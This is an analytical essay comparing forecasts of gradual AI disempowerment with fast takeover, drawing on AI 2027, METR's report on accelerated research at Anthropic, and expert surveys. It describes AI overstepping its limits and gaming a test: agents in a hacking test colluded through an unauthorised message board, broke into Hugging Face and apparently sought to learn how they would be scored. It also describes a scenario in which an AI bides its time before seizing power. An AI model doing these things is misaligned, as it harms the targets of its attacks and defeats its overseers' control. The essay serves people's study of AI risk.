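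Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, they had to choose a specific goal for the AI, and he recalls giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but the takeover only requires that the AI's goal conflicts with ours.

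Other details are dispensable. The weapon hardly matters, because Lifland thinks humanity's fate is already settled once everyone defers to misaligned AI. The date was uncertain from the start. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved later by the time the story appeared, but rewriting it for 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The theft matters because it adds to the pressure to race, but close competition between American companies could do the same.

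The ending of *AI 2027* depends on three claims: AI research speeds itself up, the resulting systems keep goals that conflict with ours, and people go on giving them authority after the warning signs. The story therefore includes a chance to respond, which people miss by voting to carry on. The AI waits until it can survive without people, and by then they have put it in charge of most things, so it doesn't need to win a war against humanity at full strength. This part of the story resembles gradual disempowerment compressed into about three years.

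Lifland also points out that choosing the most likely event at every step produces a scenario with too few surprises. If a surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen. But over five years, it has an 84% chance of happening at least once if the months are independent. A detailed scenario can therefore correctly predict that some surprises will happen even if it gets nearly all the specific ones wrong.

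### How the authors graded their own story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions for 2025 in their group's scenario. They estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about eighteen months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

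The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Scores on a standard coding test rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%. The top American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the scenario. The smaller gap makes the pressure to race easier to explain without a theft.

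The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Taking the mean of the individual predictions would have given 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

By August their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also records a clearly wrong prediction. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign that this had happened. The update adds that the group's forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The probabilities are conditional on that assumption, so someone who expects governments or companies to slow down should use later dates.

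These forecasts have swung widely. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their date for AI that codes autonomously to the early 2030s. On 10 November, AI Futures Project published another update. According to its title, the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 after all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the update at length in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of a single report on progress at one company.

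None of these grades covers the whole scenario. Revenue, test scores and computing power are evidence of how quickly AI is improving, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a far more capable system would turn against people, or whether it would win.

### Does ruin have many routes?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, argues against the usual view that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. For example, on his view, someone must be able to use an early, controllable AI to prevent anyone else's AI from destroying the world, and the people working on safety must be central to how companies build their systems. If survival needs all of these conditions, ruin needs only one of them to fail, which makes ruin a disjunction.

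The logic is sound, but the probability still depends on how likely each condition is. Some of Soares's conditions look likely, especially if the others hold. One may already be close to met, since major AI companies have safety researchers who help shape their models. Soares also assumes that AI powerful enough to destroy the world will arrive, and that it will destroy the world unless people prevent it. Every route to catastrophe on his list requires both assumptions to be true, so the total probability of catastrophe can't exceed the probability that both are true, however many routes there are.

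One reply is that the risk of a takeover is conjunctive for any single AI project but disjunctive across all of them. For one project to cause a takeover, its system must seek power, its developers must fail to correct this, and the system must get access to money and computers and be strong enough to win. Each project may therefore be fairly safe. But companies will build many such systems, and a failure in any one of them could be enough to cause a takeover.

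If each of twenty projects had a 3% chance of causing a takeover and the projects were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 46%. If they all used the same safety methods and all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 3%. If developers learned from each project so that the risk halved every time, the total would stay just under 6%.

So the number of projects matters less than how fast the risk per project falls. Practice should reduce that risk, and trustworthy AI could help people monitor the next generation of systems. But later systems will be stronger, and some of their builders will be less careful. If the early projects go well and the total risk is still high, most of the danger must come from later systems. The success of safety methods on today's AI would then be weak evidence about that danger.

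### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the fast scenario. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over a long period while people stayed in control. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, and that organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In one example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because it was unsafe to let them learn from crashes.

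If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, at least three of the four assumptions become less likely. Slow learning in the real world would delay dangerous abilities, slow adoption would keep AI away from the means to overpower people, and both would give people time to respond. They also expect audits, monitoring and ordinary security measures to work even if an AI's goals are imperfect.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, often without formal approval. The paper also objects to treating the slow progress of self-driving cars as inevitable. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently wouldn't need two decades.

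The scenario depends mainly on the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military adopting AI quickly. It doesn't need every hospital and factory to do the same. The companies can use their newest models at once, and few rules prevent this.

This is a good answer about research but a weaker one about takeover. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do. In *AI 2027*, people let AI run the government and build an industrial base of robots within about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about caution applies directly to that step. An expert quoted by the Irish Examiner similarly pointed to "the enormous inertia in the real world". Rivalry between countries could overcome some of this inertia, but letting AI command an army is much riskier than letting it write code.

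They disagree about monitoring for a related reason. Kokotajlo's group agrees that monitoring can work while AI is near human level, but compares relying on it against a superintelligence to relying on a good password against a foreign intelligence service. That comparison depends on the first assumption, because ordinary security may be enough if AI never gets that far ahead of people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because its true probability might be zero. Kokotajlo's group compares this view to that of some commentators in early March 2020, who discounted a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. The COVID example shows that such assumptions can all turn out true, but not how often they do. The group itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when they didn't all turn out true.

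### Is AI research speeding itself up?

For a fast takeover, AI has to help build better AI, which then helps even more. Whether this process accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, but the next one takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third about seven. If the next one takes 2.5 times as much work instead, the second takes fifteen months and the third about nineteen, so progress slows down even though AI is helping.

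The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

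This was more than some informed observers had expected. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In February, Kokotajlo's group had rated AI's contribution to research as behind schedule. The group later calculated that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

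There are several reasons for caution. The scores come from Anthropic's own benchmark index, which measures tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real progress. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the exaggeration could be large. It compares the lengths of programming tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete in half of its attempts. Compared with METR's usual tasks, the length is about 20 times as great for tasks that are cheap and easy to check, but only a half to a third as great for typical work inside AI companies. The choice of a promising line of research is hard to check, and a system could excel at programming long before it could make that choice well.

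Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic removed much of it from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish explaining that the details could help competitors go faster. He accepts that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. People still direct the research, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

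METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but Infobae adds that METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident in that conclusion. A year of faster progress fits the first of the two patterns above, but progress could still shift to the second once AI has made the easier improvements.

Even people who trust the report draw different conclusions from it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%, though he considers the situation extremely urgent. The first assumption looks considerably more likely than it did at the start of 2026, but it is far from certain.

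### Have AI systems acted against people's wishes?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board, although the test should have kept them apart. They seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them.

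The incident makes the second assumption more believable. Systems pursued an aim their operators hadn't given them and worked together to break into a real company. But doing well on a test is a narrow aim, and nothing in METR's account suggests a lasting plan to gain power over people. It is still unknown whether a much more capable system would develop such a plan.

It is weak evidence for the third assumption. Breaking into one company is very different from overpowering a society that can disconnect computers, arrest accomplices and use armed force. An AI would have to keep control, perhaps for years, while people tried to take it back. None of the 2026 evidence comes close to testing that.

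The Indian Express reports that after several hacking incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Evidence for conflicting goals, the second assumption, can therefore make a failed response, the fourth, less likely. A forecaster who raises the probability of the second because of Hugging Face should consider lowering that of the fourth, although the call may not lead to a slowdown.

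### Failing for decades or failing once

Both kinds of scenario need corrective responses to fail, but in different ways.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Fast takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI must be able to do | Nearly all work, better or more cheaply than people | Gain power far more effectively than the best humans |
| Must AI work against its operators? | No | Yes |
| How it gets power | People hand it over | It seizes power, or people hand it over without knowing its goals |
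| When people can respond | Repeatedly, over decades | Mostly before the AI is strong enough to resist |
| Permanence | A further assumption | Likely if the takeover succeeds |

A small chance of correction each year adds up over a long period. If society has a 5% chance of correcting a slow harm in any year, and the years are independent, the chance that it still hasn't done so after thirty years is about 21%. In a fast scenario with only one year to act, even a 50% chance of correction that year would leave a 50% chance of failure.

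The years are unlikely to be independent, however. The same companies may block reform every year, and a forecaster may not know how strong they are. If the yearly chance of correction is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the chance of no correction in thirty years is 39%. Using the average of 5.5% would give only 18%. Failure also becomes more likely if people lose the power to respond as the harm grows, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

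The fast scenario also gives people more time than it first appears to, because they can prepare before the dangerous system exists by improving security, testing models or agreeing to slow down. In *AI 2027*, the warnings come months before people lose control, and in the other ending a different vote leads to survival. Lifland admits, though, that people in that ending are luckier than they deserve to be, because a few months isn't long enough to be sure their AI is safe.

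When a forecaster thinks it will be too late to act depends on the event they have in mind. In November, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. As Mowshowitz explains, the point of no return can come well before a visible takeover, and the takeover well before anyone dies. Someone who dates the catastrophe by the deaths will count the years before them as time to act, even if people had already lost the ability to act.

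### How slow harm can make a takeover easier

Slow and fast scenarios share some assumptions. Gradual disempowerment and takeover both need very capable AI, and both become more likely if companies and countries fear falling behind. Evidence that AI progress was about to stall would lower both probabilities, and an enforceable international agreement would reduce both dangers. The companion scenario shares fewer of these assumptions, since today's AI may already be capable enough to hold people's attention.

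A slow harm can also make a takeover easier. If governments and companies already rely on AI for advice and routine decisions, a misaligned system has less power left to seize. People who are attached to their AI companions may oppose switching off the systems behind them. A society that has lost trust in its institutions may struggle to agree on an emergency response. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November 2026 writers on AI were debating "Handoverism", the idea of giving power to very capable AI. If people handed over power willingly, the final loss of control could be sudden even after years of gradual steps towards it.

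Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that AI badly weakens institutions over the next few decades, and that the chance of a takeover is 10% if they weaken and 4% if they don't. The total chance of a takeover is then 5.8%, and in more than half of those cases the slow damage comes first. The chance of weakened institutions, a takeover, or both is 32.8%.

Slow harms and fast catastrophes can also make each other less likely. Visible damage from AI could lead to strict rules that make a later takeover harder. A takeover in 2029 would cut short any harm that needed until 2045 to develop, so a forecaster who raises the probability of a very early takeover should slightly lower the probability of later slow harms.

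## What do experts say when asked to compare slow and fast risks?

Researchers have seldom asked experts to compare slow and fast AI risks directly. The closest recent attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The average answers were close, at about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals, the risk most like an AI takeover, and 18% for the concentration of power and wealth, which can happen gradually. But the deadline was short, and "catastrophe" covered a wide range of outcomes.

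### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 10 points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for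 environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
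| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The order within the table means little. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power, so a different sample of experts could easily have put these two in the opposite order.

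The categories also don't divide neatly into slow and fast. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from criminals, an AI's own goals or an accident, so the 21.5% is not the probability of a takeover. "Concentration of power" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could count a large rise in inequality even if voters kept their influence. Competition between developers can contribute to both slow and fast harms.

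### Why overreliance ranked both 20th and 8th

Overreliance is the category closest to the companion scenario. It means trusting or depending on AI, emotionally or otherwise, in ways that can cause harm and weaken social ties. It ranked 20th of the 24 risks by average severity, but 8th when all 272 experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most.

Different people answered the two questions, because only 111 of the experts had claimed expertise in overreliance. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the others may have chosen risks that came easily to mind, or that people care about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

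The scale supports the second explanation. The version published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, has ten columns: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democracy and privacy. None covers loneliness, emotional dependence or lost friendships. AI companions could make a generation much lonelier and still score low, unless the loneliness also led to deaths, financial losses or violations of rights.

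A risk that ranks low on average severity doesn't necessarily have a low chance of causing a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* rates harm on a five-point scale, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and averages the scores. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of causing negligible and catastrophic harm. Yet "substantial" means fewer than 100 deaths, while "catastrophic" can mean more than a million. The five risks with the highest averages all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, although their chances of causing a catastrophe ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%.

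The list of top concerns has a different limitation, because even the most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), the loss of a shared reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

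Some experts chose harms that had already begun. One picked biased decisions, misinformation and fraud because they were "unfolding right now". An expert who chooses for this reason might still think an AI-designed disease is more likely than these harms to kill a million people.

### How much the estimates depend on the response

Comparing the two scenarios gives a rough test of how much these forecasts depend on weak regulation. The chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals falls from about 17% under business as usual to 9% in the other scenario. A forecaster who considers the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall chance at 13%, or at about 15% if they gave business as usual an 80% chance.

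The estimate for concentration of power falls from 18% to 11%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts often attributed the risks that persisted to causes such as economies of scale and the links between commercial and political power. Safeguards built into a model can't remove those causes. Still, these estimates provide little support for the idea that slow harms are harder to correct than fast ones. The estimate for concentration of power fell by about 39% and the one for weapons and cyberattacks by about 43%, a difference too small to interpret with such wide confidence intervals.

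The fall in percentage points was larger for some fast risks, partly because they started higher. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the higher starting point from a belief that those risks are easier to reduce.

The scenarios also don't correspond exactly to weak and strong regulation. The pragmatic mitigations scenario includes voluntary steps by companies, and its one-sentence description left each expert to imagine a different set of measures. The business as usual scenario rules out any additional measures, but governments have adopted several since the survey, including the laws on AI companions. So the world in late 2026 is somewhere between the two scenarios.

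### A short deadline and a low bar

The five-year deadline biases the comparison against slow harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, while a gradual harm would take at least fifteen years to become catastrophic and has a 30% chance of doing so by 2050. Experts using these numbers would give the sudden catastrophe about a 5% chance by 2030 and the gradual harm 0%. If asked about 2050 instead, they would give about 22% and 30%, ranking the gradual harm higher.

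Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon so that experts could draw on trends they could already see, and because they thought ten or fifteen years would add much more uncertainty. Five years is reasonable for governments deciding what to do next, but it makes the figures a poor basis for dismissing a process that takes decades. The researchers also suspect that experts find it easier to picture a security disaster crossing the catastrophic threshold than a gradual social or economic change doing so.

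The threshold is low in at least one respect, because an outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one of the ten columns. Those top levels included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, the collapse of democracy worldwide and a total surveillance state. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech instructed experts to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

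A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. A harm that costs $20 billion a year could still meet the higher threshold if an expert added up the losses over five years.

Putting a million deaths and $100 billion at the same severity level also implies a value of $100,000 per life, whereas American regulators typically use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues give a similar example themselves, noting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

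So the 18% for concentration of power could mean that experts expect a great deal of money to end up in the wrong hands, that they fear the end of democracy, or a mix of the two. The estimates for fast risks are also ambiguous, because an expensive cyberattack and a war that kills millions both count. Only the war would come near the catastrophes people usually have in mind when they discuss an AI takeover.

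### Why the 24 figures can't be added

If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, those chances add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. One event can belong to several of the categories. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers might have led to its release.

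The probabilities of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, weapons and concentration of power add up to 60.5%. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 49%. If the two less likely ones happened only in futures where the most likely one also happened, it would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the chance of at least one, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

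Asking about each category separately can also miss a catastrophe with several causes. One expert thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, because other things, such as widespread institutional collapse, would have to go wrong too. Bales's polycrisis is such a combination. Gradual disempowerment also spans at least four of the categories: loss of human agency, concentration of power, inequality and governance failure. An expert who considers it likely may count it under all four, or under none because no single one seems sufficient.

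### A survey that compared scenarios directly

In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance a question that comes closer to comparing slow and fast scenarios, and 75 replied. Respondents had to imagine that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then divide 100% among five scenarios and "other scenarios".

One scenario was the fast takeover described in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's two-part story, one about the slow loss of human influence and the other about systems that seek influence for themselves. The other two concerned war and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, so as a group these researchers considered the slow scenario about as likely as the fast one.

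Individual respondents disagreed widely, which similar medians can hide. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers, rating their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Support theory suggests the median might have been even higher if the survey had named some of these scenarios. Most of the alternatives respondents described had never appeared in print, so debates about AI risk may have focused too heavily on a few well-known scenarios.

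All these percentages are conditional on a catastrophe, so a researcher who expects one and a researcher who thinks one is very unlikely could both give the slow scenario 12%.

The definition of an AI catastrophe was also a problem, because it covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by making different decisions about AI. Strictly, this includes a nuclear war that happens because nobody built an AI capable of preventing it. One reader objected that the question mixed the dangers of too much AI with those of too little. The researchers admitted that they should have explained the definition better, but guessed that few respondents were thinking of such cases.

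Of those who replied, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field. The survey's designers cautioned that respondents may have done so because they had come to think something else would happen first, not because they found a fast takeover less plausible. These opinions are from 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT.

### Larger surveys and a forecasting tournament

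General surveys of AI researchers have many more participants but less specific questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so concern extends well beyond AI risk specialists. But such outcomes could result from a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of human influence, and the answers don't show which the respondents considered more likely.

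Just over two thirds of the respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The same survey shows how much wording can matter. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as the result of careful forecasting. A difference of a few percentage points between estimates for a slow risk and a fast one is unlikely to be more reliable.

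An earlier survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), came closer to asking about speed. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines surpassing human workers at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. About 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right, while half thought it was probably wrong. These researchers mostly expected change over decades, but they answered long before AI did much AI research.

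Experts who write essays instead of giving probabilities may emphasise other dangers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked experts how people could stay resilient as AI spreads, and reports that the loss of human agency worried them most. Roger Spitz, a futurist quoted by Government Technology, similarly argued that the existential danger may come from dependence on systems that people don't understand. The topic probably influenced the answers, since people asked about resilience are likely to write about habits, skills and everyday decisions, and few would describe an AI seizing power within a week.

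Forecasting tournaments use stricter definitions and produce much lower estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3% among the AI experts and about 0.4% among the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for a disaster by 2030 that kills about 800 million people.

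Those figures and the Delphi study's 17% for AI pursuing its own goals could both be right, although they look incompatible. If one in fifty of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind killed 800 million people, the 17% would imply a 0.34% chance of a catastrophe that deadly. The tournament question also counted only deaths, so it would not count a catastrophe in which humans lost all influence over the economy but nobody died.

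### How much weight can these answers bear?

Most of the people in the Delphi study had no record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, but they chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart requires detailed knowledge. They add that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a wide range, since 2% and 17% are within an order of magnitude of each other. Superforecasters have better records, though mostly on questions resolved within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

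The way people joined the study may also have raised the estimates. Of 826 experts invited directly or referred by a participant, 163 completed the survey. Others put themselves forward, and people who are worried about AI are more likely to do that. This could also affect the ranking of the risks, unless it raised every estimate equally. People rated only their own subjects, so each risk had a different group of raters, and the gap between the estimates for two risks partly reflects who rated them. For example, specialists in misalignment may be more alarmed about misalignment than specialists in inequality are about inequality.

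Even with mitigations, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks. These include toxic content, unequal performance across groups and the welfare of AI systems, which had no column in the severity table. A few very high answers can produce such averages. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5.9%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. Some experts may also have been reluctant to give any of the five severity levels a probability near zero, much as people making staged estimates avoid extreme numbers.

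Critics who consider AI risk probabilities too unreliable to guide policy could cite all of this. Saeri and colleagues reply that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. Dividing their highest estimates by ten still leaves about 2%. A 2% chance would be alarming for an event that kills a million people, but much less so for one that costs $100 billion, so their argument depends on which kind of catastrophe the experts meant.

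The answers are also about a year old. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and METR has found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, both of which might lead the experts to raise their estimates for fast risks. Meta's settlement and the new laws on AI companions also came later, and might make some slow harms look easier to correct.

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as frequencies measured or checked against events. As evidence of relative concern, the percentages count against the claim that experts see only takeovers or only social harm as serious. But the gap of about one percentage point between concentration of power and AI pursuing its own goals is too small to show which is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
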